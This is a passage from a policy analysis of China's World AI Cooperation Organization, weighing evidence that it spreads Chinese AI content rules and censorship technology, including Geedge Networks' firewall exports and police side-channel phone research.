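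Caster accepts that China's bid for leadership is "more aspirational than impactful" for now, and he names no country that has changed its rules in this way. The best evidence of China's influence would be a government that adopted a rule after working with China and had shown no interest in it before.

Two American rights groups have voiced similar worries about Chinese AI, though not about WAICO itself. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's latest annual survey, mentions concerns that AI models can reinforce censorship by regimes such as China's and Russia's. The survey does not mention WAICO, but it covers events only up to May 2026. Two weeks before the signing, the Human Rights Foundation (HRF, 2026) urged American policymakers not to overlook the Communist Party's censorship and surveillance when they cooperate with China on AI.

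### Common positions at the United Nations

Two months before the launch, Basu (2026) predicted in the Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI* that China would use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus among governments and then coordinate their positions at the UN.

Suppose the UN is negotiating a text on AI safety. WAICO's members could meet in Shanghai beforehand and agree on wording that stresses sovereignty and public order but leaves out free expression. Diplomats from small countries, who cannot follow every negotiation closely, might welcome a ready-made position. The 38 founding members are about a fifth of the UN's 193 states, which is far too few to pass a General Assembly resolution but enough to hold up a text meant to pass by consensus.

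China can already do much of this without WAICO. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution by consensus that linked AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also co-chair a "group of friends" on AI training and skills, whose eighty members are countries and UN bodies. WAICO has only about half as many members, so it would give China a permanent staff and regular meetings rather than extra votes.

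The 2024 resolution is weak evidence for HRIC's fear. It was adopted by consensus, so no government forced a vote, including those in Washington and Europe, and such resolutions are not binding. The Assembly also adopted an American-led resolution on AI that year, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes, and in December 2025 it adopted one on human rights and digital technologies. Basu does not name any government that changed its content rules because of the Chinese text.

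Caster worries more about where governments negotiate. He argues that China supports the parts of the UN system where states decide, and is less supportive of the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and campaigners take part. In the week after the signing, China presented a position paper at a new UN body on the security of information technology. China asserted in the paper that all countries have the right to choose their own path of digital development, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Caster reads this claim as a defence of state control over information.

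The UN has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Magliveras (2026) thinks the UN's current efforts cannot produce binding rules, and that this makes an organisation such as WAICO more important. He asks how the UN could leave WAICO out of the Dialogue if WAICO wrote its own rules. In 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between WAICO and the Dialogue. Magliveras adds that any Chinese influence on the UN talks through WAICO "remains to be seen".

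Rights groups have also been trying to shape the Dialogue. In March, ARTICLE 19 (2026) asked for a multistakeholder process that would lead to AI rules compatible with human rights. The Global Digital Rights Coalition made a similar request in May, according to Global Partners Digital's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026). Some governments agree. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promotes internet freedom, called on governments not to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

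Basu says the United States has left the Freedom Online Coalition and cut its spending on cyber diplomacy. It has also retreated from the international AI agreements it used to support, while China's position at the UN has stayed much the same. If future UN texts adopt more Chinese wording, the American retreat may explain as much of the change as WAICO does.

### Training officials

Xi offered 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, or 1,000 a year. Divided equally among the 37 other founding members, that would be about 27 people a year from each, but the offer is open to developing countries in general, so the real figure is probably lower. A group that small could still matter if it included the officials drafting their country's first AI law. China, rather than WAICO, promised the places, and The Next Web notes that the figure comes from state media and has not been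 independently confirmed.

Whether the courses spread China's approach depends more on what they teach than on how many people attend. A course on spotting crop disease with AI would not spread censorship, but a course on testing chatbots could easily use China's national standard as its textbook. Students would then see "harming the national image" on a safety checklist alongside discrimination and leaks of personal data. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) gives no syllabus for the 5,000 places. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes its earlier AI courses as help with infrastructure, and lists health care, farming and disaster warnings among the fields that have benefited from its wider plan.

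China's older courses on managing the internet are more worrying. Freedom House reported in 2018 that Chinese officials had held training or seminars on new media or information management with representatives of 36 of the 65 countries it surveyed. On one visit in 2017, foreign officials toured a company that sold systems for monitoring and guiding public opinion. Vietnamese officials attended a course in April 2017, and the following year Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law that closely resembled China's. Freedom House also pointed to Tanzania's restrictive new rules on online media, which followed growing activity by Chinese companies and officials in Africa. Vietnam and Tanzania both joined WAICO on 31 July 2026.

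Vietnam is the closest precedent for the process Caster describes, because its officials took a course in China before Vietnam passed its law. But it is hard to know how much the course mattered. Vietnam's Communist Party had restricted online speech for years and could have read China's law without the course. The government may also have already wanted such a law and sent officials to China to learn how to write one. In that case, the course would have affected the law's wording, and perhaps how quickly it passed, more than the decision to have it.

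Xi also promised centres for applying AI with six regional groups, which will give the training permanent locations. Basu expects WAICO to expand a network that already includes a centre in Shanghai for the BRICS countries and another with Laos. He accepts that these centres offer poorer countries real opportunities, but objects that China would probably keep control over how the underlying technology works.

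Publishing the course materials would settle much of this argument. If they covered computing and farming but not content rules, the training would closely resemble other countries' technical aid.

### Technical standards

The founding agreement lets members align their governance rules and technical standards, and Xi used almost the same words in his launch speech. On the same day, Chinese ministries released an Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development with eight initiatives. According to LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026), these include work on data and computing power, joint development of rules and standards, and collaboration on AI safety. The plan does not name WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". If so, China drafted that list before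 WAICO had chosen its leaders or approved a budget.

A Chinese content rule could spread this way without any pressure from Beijing. For example, a communications regulator in a small country might have to approve chatbots but employ nobody who can test them. If WAICO offered a checklist adapted from the Chinese standard, with sample questions and pass marks, the regulator could adopt it whole because it would be free and ready to use. Local officials would then have to decide what harms their own country's national image. The rule would protect their president and might not benefit Xi at all.

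SESEC considers something like this possible because most members have limited technical capabilities, but calls it an "open question" whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. WAICO has no track record yet because it is still preparing to operate. Neither Caster nor Basu gives an example of a foreign government that has adopted China's content-security tests for AI. Their concern here is a forecast, with less evidence than the concern about training, for which there is at least the Vietnamese case.

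Wanting other countries to use one's rules is also ordinary. Basu compares China's aims with the way the United States shaped the early internet to suit its values and companies, and Caster describes the European Union as a competitor for the same kind of influence. The objection therefore has to be to the political items in the Chinese standard, which a member could leave out.

Members could even quote Xi in support of doing so. In his speech, he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably with American limits on exports to China in mind. A Brazilian delegate could point out that treating a satirical poem about a president as a security risk also stretches the concept a long way.

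Some shared standards would make people safer. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, notes studies in which jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its limits, worked more easily on leading Chinese models than on comparable Western ones. If WAICO promoted stricter testing, users in many countries would benefit. Xi also spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* cites this phrase as evidence that China is willing to cooperate on the most serious dangers. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI and has no obvious reason to portray China favorably.

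This makes HRIC's question harder for governments to answer in practice. They would be tempted to accept whole a standard that treats both jailbreaks and political criticism as safety issues, and a country that refused to sign because of the political part could appear to oppose safety testing. Members would do better to negotiate the two subjects separately.

### Chinese open-weight models

Blablová thinks reading WAICO mainly as a body for setting norms may be "the wrong starting point". On present evidence, she sees it mostly as a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects norms to spread with infrastructure and models rather than through documents, because Chinese open-weight models are cheap and their licences allow almost any use.

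Chinese open-source models have spread widely. According to The Next Web, which cites figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. Developers have made more than 300,000 modified versions of Qwen. Xinhua puts total downloads of all Chinese open-source models at over 10 billion.

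These download counts are a poor measure of how many people use the models. One company's servers may download the same file thousands of times, while a chatbot with a million users can run on a single download. The counts for Qwen and its American rivals may also cover different periods. Most importantly for WAICO, none of the figures is broken down by country, so they can't be used to tell whether a ministry in Dar es Salaam is more likely to use Qwen than one in Abuja. The Chinese lead is large enough to take seriously as a worldwide trend, but it doesn't measure influence over WAICO's members.

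Basu fears that any Chinese model might automatically censor content about liberal ideas such as the right to protest, wherever someone runs it. Tests of Chinese models have given more mixed results, with large differences between models, languages and hosts. But some of the problems go beyond China's own affairs. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, cites European assessments in which leading Chinese models gave distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Wang (2026), in *The Global Danger of China's State-Controlled AI Models*, complains that the debate over Kimi K3 has been about economic competition and national security, with far less attention to how the spread of such models could affect the information people receive.

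Using a heavily censored model does not change a country's law. A Zambian student who gets an evasive answer about Tiananmen loses some information, but this does not mean Zambia's government has accepted political censorship as part of AI safety. The change HRIC fears would need a further step, such as a ministry buying a chatbot for public services, noticing that it avoids politics, and deciding that all chatbots should do the same. That is conceivable, and many officials would find a chatbot that never criticises the government convenient, but the critics do not cite a case of this happening.

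WAICO could speed up the spread of Chinese models, because one of its jobs is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it. China would probably be the main supplier. A member looking for a cheap system could find a Chinese one through WAICO before comparing the alternatives. WAICO could also strengthen buyers' position by letting them negotiate together. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, for instance, could jointly ask a Chinese developer for a model that answers political questions freely.

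The developers also need to stay in business. Alicia García Herrero, chief economist for Asia Pacific and the Middle East at the bank Natixis, argues in the same CEIAS collection that China wants to make open-weight systems the global default, especially in the Global South, where price matters more than a small difference in performance. But when anyone can download a model, its developer cannot charge much for it, and she doubts that Chinese companies will earn enough to keep competing. If they ran short of money, new models would come out more slowly.

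### Controls with domestic causes

Basu thinks other countries restrict or monitor the internet mostly because of domestic politics, and are not simply copying China. He recalls that China's national internet filter found few imitators at first. Today Iran and Russia, but also democracies such as India and Indonesia, shut down networks, block content or monitor users. Their choices do help China indirectly, since the idea of a free and open internet is easier to challenge when democracies depart from it too.

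Several examples in Vesteinsson's survey could be mistaken for effects of WAICO. In August 2026, a month after Kyrgyzstan signed the founding agreement, its authorities proposed extending a state company's monopoly on international internet traffic, which makes surveillance and censorship much easier. But the president had created the monopoly by decree in July 2025, a year before the signing. Georgia's rating fell from "Free" to "Partly Free" in the year to May 2026, also before it joined. Governments that are already tightening control may find WAICO more attractive than others do. Comparing members with non-members would then exaggerate WAICO's influence, unless the comparison accounted for trends in each country before it joined.

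Rules made in the name of AI safety have also affected political speech in countries outside WAICO. In February 2026 India ordered companies to label AI-generated content. The same rules gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove any content the authorities flag, and civil society groups fear that the government will use this power against journalism and satire. Lawmakers in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí restricted AI-generated impersonation and disinformation. In May the authorities used the law to arrest two online journalists who had reported on a video accusing the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

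The Mexican arrests are close to the censorship in the name of AI safety that HRIC fears, since officials used an AI rule with a reasonable purpose against reporting on a politician. HRIC's worry is therefore well founded, but China is only one possible source of such censorship. Vesteinsson does not attribute the arrests to Chinese influence, and Mexico had not joined WAICO.

Rules can also spread from democracies by example, without a new international organisation. Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, the first of its kind, took effect in December 2025, and Indonesia brought in its own in March 2026. Indonesia already had a system of age checks, so Australia may have influenced only the timing or the age limit.

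### China's case for WAICO

China describes WAICO mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI. Xi said it should help prevent "new historical injustice", meaning that poor countries could fall behind in AI as they did in earlier waves of technology. His promises in Shanghai included giving 30 countries access to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. Flood warnings seem unlikely to spread censorship, and they would be useful to countries that flood every year.

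Researchers at Fudan University warn that without effective cooperation, developing countries may long remain suppliers of data, customers and "rule adopters". On this view, poorer countries already face the danger that critics see in WAICO, that of having to follow other people's rules, because American and European companies and governments wrote most of the current ones. WAICO would give these countries a place to help write new rules. The argument holds only if they do help write them, since a member that took ready-made standards from Beijing would still be a rule adopter.

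China has also made commitments that count against exporting its content rules. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it asked states to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying AI products and services abroad. A Chinese plan on AI ethics, released on 17 July 2026, calls on countries to develop approaches suited to their own circumstances, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*. A Chinese official who pressed Kenya to adopt China's list of political risks would contradict both documents, but could still offer the list to a government that asked for it.

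The help may still serve political aims. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a paper from the University of Łódź in Poland, finds that China uses the gap between rich and poor countries to present itself as the leader of the Global South, and connects AI governance with infrastructure, training and long-term political alignment. Blablová expects WAICO to bring China more partners, steady support for its positions at the UN and new channels for Chinese AI. She is sceptical that WAICO will set norms, but she agrees with Basu about the UN and partly with HRIC about the models.

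António Guterres supported WAICO for a different reason. He told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua. He was arguing for giving more countries a say, which WAICO does at least formally. That remark does not endorse China's content rules, and Xinhua does not quote him on censorship or free expression.

### What members want and what they have promised

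Many governments seem to see WAICO as a matter of economics and public services, judging by whom they chose to sign for them. Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister is also its minister for AI and digital development, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, the minister for public management and innovation, who appears in a photograph of the ceremony in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). None of the three is mainly responsible for the media or policing speech.

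Airlangga called AI "the next chapter" in Indonesia's cooperation with China. Lingua Sinica, a publication that follows Chinese-language media, points out that Xinhua quoted him without independent comment on what Indonesia's involvement would mean. His remark is still informative because it places WAICO in a long series of economic dealings between the two countries. An economic minister would probably judge the organization by investment and skills before asking about its effect on free expression.

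American policy may be pushing some countries towards China. Blablová cites rapid changes in Washington, including brief export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, and suggests China could seem the more predictable partner. In August, according to The Next Web, the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI against "duplicative initiatives". The draft did not name China or WAICO, and officials had not sent it at the time. Basu argues that developing countries should not have to choose between the two powers, and most of them would probably agree.

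Basu also doubts that these countries will adopt China's whole vision. In May he could write that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing, but the signatures of July and August have made that point out of date. His other points hold up better. He notes that governments use Chinese AI products and attend Chinese seminars selectively, and that a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy has not fully persuaded them to accept state control of the internet. Many are open to China's emphasis on public order but also see value in human-rights safeguards.

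Several members would have to break their own laws to copy China's political limits. Brazil's constitution forbids all political, ideological and artistic censorship. South Africa's constitution protects the freedom to receive and share information, except for war propaganda, incitement to imminent violence and certain kinds of hate speech. Kenya was an early member of the Freedom Online Coalition. If a government in any of these countries told chatbot companies to block criticism of the president, it could expect a lawsuit.

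Constitutional guarantees don't always prevent state control of information. Indonesia's constitution protects the right to seek and share information through all available channels, yet Basu counts Indonesia among the democracies that have increased state control online. If Indonesia restricted chatbots' political answers, investigators would have to ask whether its officials got the idea from Shanghai or from Indonesia's own earlier laws.

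Campaigners in developing countries who complain about unequal access, much as Xi does, do not necessarily see China as the alternative to American dominance. In July two networks of 45 and 26 civil society organisations sent a joint statement to the UN's Global Dialogue. CADE reports that they blamed "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" for dominating AI and asked for an approach led by the Global South and based on human rights.

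## Surveillance and censorship technology in China and abroad

HRIC's July report also covers two tools unrelated to chatbots. One is a police method for identifying which apps a phone is running, and the other helps the Great Firewall, China's national internet filter, better recognize VPNs. Chinese companies already sell filtering technology abroad. Investigators have named four foreign governments as customers of one such company, Geedge Networks, and all four joined WAICO after the sales. There is no sign that WAICO has handled any such equipment.

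### Reading a phone from its signals

A working phone gives off faint electromagnetic signals that change with what its processor is doing. Opening a map and making a video call run different instructions on the processor, so they produce different patterns. Someone who records enough examples can train software to match each pattern to an app.

Researchers at the People's Public Security University of China identified which apps and functions a smartphone was running from the low-frequency radio signals it leaked, as Kong reports in *Chinese researchers find a peephole to any smartphone in its leaked radio signal* (2026). They tested an iPhone 15 Pro, a Xiaomi 15 Pro and an Oppo Reno 13, and achieved up to 99.07% accuracy. The apps and functions included Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), WeChat video calls, Baidu Maps, text messages and the camera. The researchers suggest that police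 could use the method to support other evidence.

The method works without access to the phone's operating system or stored data. Neither encryption nor flight mode stops the processor from giving off signals. These signals should reveal much less than the phone's contents would. They can show that someone is on a WeChat video call, but probably not who is on the other end or what they are saying. They also show only what the phone is doing at the time, so an idle seized phone would reveal very little.

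Pan's *Sensing and Communication via EM Side-channel* describes an earlier system, MagThief, that recognised app launches with an average accuracy of 98.6% and visited websites with 90.4%. The police university may therefore have mainly adapted a known technique for forensic work.

The method's usefulness for surveillance depends mostly on how close the sensor has to be to the phone, which the accuracy figure does not indicate. HRIC gives no distance and mentions no test outside a laboratory. The signals are faint, so the sensor probably has to be nearby. If so, an officer could perhaps use the method on a suspect at the next table, but not on a crowd.

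Even with a longer range, errors would be a problem in a crowd. If one phone in 1,000 at a railway station were running a banned app, and the method wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about ten phones that weren't running the app for every one that was. The "any smartphone" in Kong's headline also goes beyond the tests, which covered only three phone models.

Chinese police already have a more powerful tool, Massistant, though they need physical access to the phone to use it. Lookout (2025), an American mobile-security company, examined the program, which collects text messages, images, audio, contacts and location data. Massistant is probably the successor to an older tool that researchers traced to Meiya Pico, a publicly listed Chinese company. Meiya Pico also supplies surveillance hardware and software to foreign police forces and trains their officers. This trade is probably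 a bigger concern for people outside China than an experiment on three phones.

Other countries could learn about the signal research without a deal with China. It appeared on 22 May 2026 in Radioengineering, a journal of Czech and Slovak technical universities that puts full papers online.

### How the Great Firewall recognises VPNs

A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through another server, which hides the final destination from anyone watching the connection. The traffic can still have recognisable features, such as the form of the first messages between the device and the server, or the size and timing of the data packets. A filter can compare these features with those of known VPNs. Some filters also contact a suspected server to see whether it responds as a VPN would.

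If the authorities can recognise a VPN but not read its traffic, they might learn that someone is using a particular service but not which foreign news site that person is visiting. HRIC points out that they could still track which VPNs people use, find out which ones still work and decide what to block next. They could also block an unapproved service while leaving alone the state-approved VPNs that businesses use. If the filter can also link traffic to a phone subscriber, the police may be able to find the user.

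HRIC bases its claim on leaked documents, which it says revealed that the Great Firewall's ability to identify common tools had been "significantly upgraded". In its text, HRIC does not name the documents or their first publisher, or explain how they were authenticated. Two months earlier, *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) used leaked data to study VPN use and described a crackdown that has made VPNs harder for ordinary people in China to get. It is unclear whether HRIC was referring to the same material.

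An earlier leak better supports HRIC's general point. Wu reports in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages became public on 11 September 2025. The files came from Geedge Networks and the MESA Lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall.

There are good reasons to think the files are genuine. Peymann reports in *China's Geedge Networks supplies censorship systems to countries* that several news outlets and other organisations spent a year examining more than 100,000 documents. Computer scientists later built a working copy of Geedge's firewall from the leaked code, and others compared the files with measurements of real censorship. It would be extremely hard to forge both a working firewall and years of office correspondence about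 it.

*Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship technology*, a news report, describes one set of files that lists nine commercial VPNs as "resolved" and gives ways to identify and filter their traffic. It also says that the Great Firewall had long had similar abilities and that most commercial VPNs were already inaccessible from China. HRIC is therefore probably right that the authorities can recognise particular VPNs, but the size of any recent upgrade is much less certain.

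The leak also suggests that the Great Firewall is made up of several systems. Geedge built separate filters in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, according to HRIC's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*. These filters can identify and block VPNs and monitor people's online activity in real time. A website that the national filter allows may therefore still be blocked in Xinjiang.

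### What Geedge sold abroad

Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, which inspects the traffic passing through a country's networks. *The Internet Coup*, a report by the digital-security research group InterSecLab, analyses the system. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship and so has a stake in the subject, the gateway looks inside data packets, probes suspected servers, monitors mobile subscribers and uses machine learning to classify traffic. A government can use it to block or slow particular services, or to cut people off from the internet.

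The files include deployment schedules and contacts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and an unnamed fifth country. This table combines accounts from Lantern and from Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

| Customer | Start of Geedge's work | What the accounts describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kazakhstan | 2018 | Geedge's first client; filtering and VPN blocking |
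| Ethiopia | Before the leak in September 2025 | Filtering and VPN blocking, with rules written for the country |
| Pakistan | 2023 | A more powerful version of an existing system, able to track local traffic and block circumvention tools |
| Myanmar | 2023 | Filtering and VPN blocking, two years after the military coup |

The leaked files are strong evidence that Geedge delivered these systems, but weaker evidence of how governments used them day to day. The best independent evidence comes from Myanmar. Lantern reports that OONI, a volunteer-based project that measures internet censorship, found access to the circumvention tool Psiphon "highly limited" there from June 2024 to March 2025. Geedge's system could have caused this, but a measurement from a user's phone cannot show whose equipment blocked the connection.

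Global Voices reports that the digital-rights group Access Now counted 21 internet shutdowns in Pakistan in 2024, and that the country's telecoms regulator acknowledged more than 100,000 cases of blocking content. Geedge can be responsible for only some of this, because Pakistan had a monitoring system before Geedge arrived, and a government can also shut down a network by ordering phone companies to switch it off.

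Geedge wrote different blocking rules for each customer, so these sales did not necessarily spread China's own political taboos. Pakistan's regulator cited "morality", "national security" and "incitement of hate" among its reasons for blocking. A Chinese firewall is more useful than a Chinese chatbot to a government that wants to silence its own critics, because the government can choose what the firewall blocks. The chatbot may not answer questions about Tiananmen even when its foreign owner wants it to.

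According to Lantern, InterSecLab argues in its report that Geedge's ties to the MESA Lab also give the company's customers indirect access to the lab's later improvements. If the lab found a better way to recognise a VPN in Fujian, the same method could reach Kazakhstan in an update.

Chinese companies other than Geedge have also supplied this technology abroad. Slides from a presentation to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on *Shadows of Control*, Amnesty International's research into Pakistan, list two subsidiaries of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, ELINC China and CEIEC. ELINC China helped with the early setup of Pakistan's current monitoring system. CEIEC, which the first Trump administration blacklisted, had already exported firewall technology to Venezuela.

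### Western suppliers

The investigations also name Western companies. Geedge took over in Pakistan after the Canadian company Sandvine ended its contract in 2023. Global Voices attributes Sandvine's exit to political pressure from American sanctions. Geedge apparently kept using Sandvine's hardware in Pakistan's firewall.

Follow the Money's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025) traced other links to companies in the European Union. The Dutch outlet worked with newsrooms in Germany, Austria and Canada, with help from Amnesty International, InterSecLab and others. One of the companies was Thales, a French defence and technology group, which replied that it "has nothing to do with the surveillance function" of Geedge's product and that the Chinese software could work without Thales's product. The reply does not rule out a commercial connection, but a company whose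 component has an ordinary use is in a very different position from one that designs a censorship system.

Lantern concludes from Sandvine's departure that sanctions on Western suppliers create gaps for Chinese ones to fill. Pakistan is only one case, but it shows that a government with money and existing equipment can replace a supplier fairly quickly. It also suggests the demand came from Pakistan's own government, which had wanted to monitor the internet well before a Chinese company offered to help.

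The Chinese company Geedge operates much like surveillance companies in the West, according to reporting quoted in the security expert Bruce Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*. It works with universities, adapts to each client's needs and reuses competitors' leftover equipment. Several American surveillance firms also began as academic projects and grew by winning government contracts.

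### The overlap with WAICO

Four Geedge customers, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, as did Venezuela. The presence of all four customers is very unlikely to be pure chance. If WAICO's 37 founding members other than China were a random selection from the other 192 UN members, the odds of including all four would be about 1 in 800.

But governments with close political and economic ties to China are more likely both to buy Chinese equipment and to join an organisation that China proposes. Those ties would produce the same overlap between buyers and members even if WAICO had no connection to Geedge.

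WAICO also cannot have caused the known sales, which predate it. Geedge's work in Kazakhstan began in 2018, seven years before China proposed the organisation, and its work in Pakistan and Myanmar began in 2023. The sales required only a contract with the supplier, and all four governments were customers before the files leaked in September 2025, when WAICO was still a proposal.

Most of WAICO's founding members, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, are not among Geedge's known customers, but the list may be incomplete. One customer country remains unidentified, and Geedge claims more than 40 service providers as clients under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, according to Lantern.

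### What a real link would look like

WAICO could become involved in this trade through its job of matching buyers and suppliers of AI, though HRIC does not claim that it has supplied surveillance equipment. Suppose Zambia's telecoms regulator asked for software to detect online fraud, and WAICO put the regulator in touch with a Chinese company whose product could also recognise and block VPNs. If the regulator bought the product and used it against an opposition news site, WAICO would have helped spread information control, even if everyone involved had described the project as fraud prevention.

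The founding agreement's restriction to civilian AI probably would not prevent this. Geedge's gateway uses machine learning to classify traffic, so a supplier could plausibly present it as an AI product, whereas a traditional firewall might not count as AI.

The clearest evidence of a link would be a WAICO project that supplied filtering or policing systems, or a contract for such systems that WAICO arranged or paid for. A course in which staff from Geedge or Meiya Pico taught foreign officials to use their companies' products would also be a link, but a weaker one unless a purchase followed. A donation to WAICO from either company would deserve attention too.

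If Kazakhstan upgraded its Geedge system next year, that would be weak evidence of WAICO's influence, because its relationship with the company began in 2018. A first purchase by a country such as Kenya would be stronger evidence, but investigators would still need to find out whether WAICO played any part, since Chinese companies already have their own sales staff and help from Chinese embassies.

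WAICO has had little to hide so far, because it was still preparing for full operations in November 2026. Once it is running, a lack of publicly known filtering projects will be only modestly reassuring, because the details of Geedge's foreign contracts came out through a leak, years after the first contract began. WAICO could make its role much easier to check by publishing its projects, suppliers and donors.
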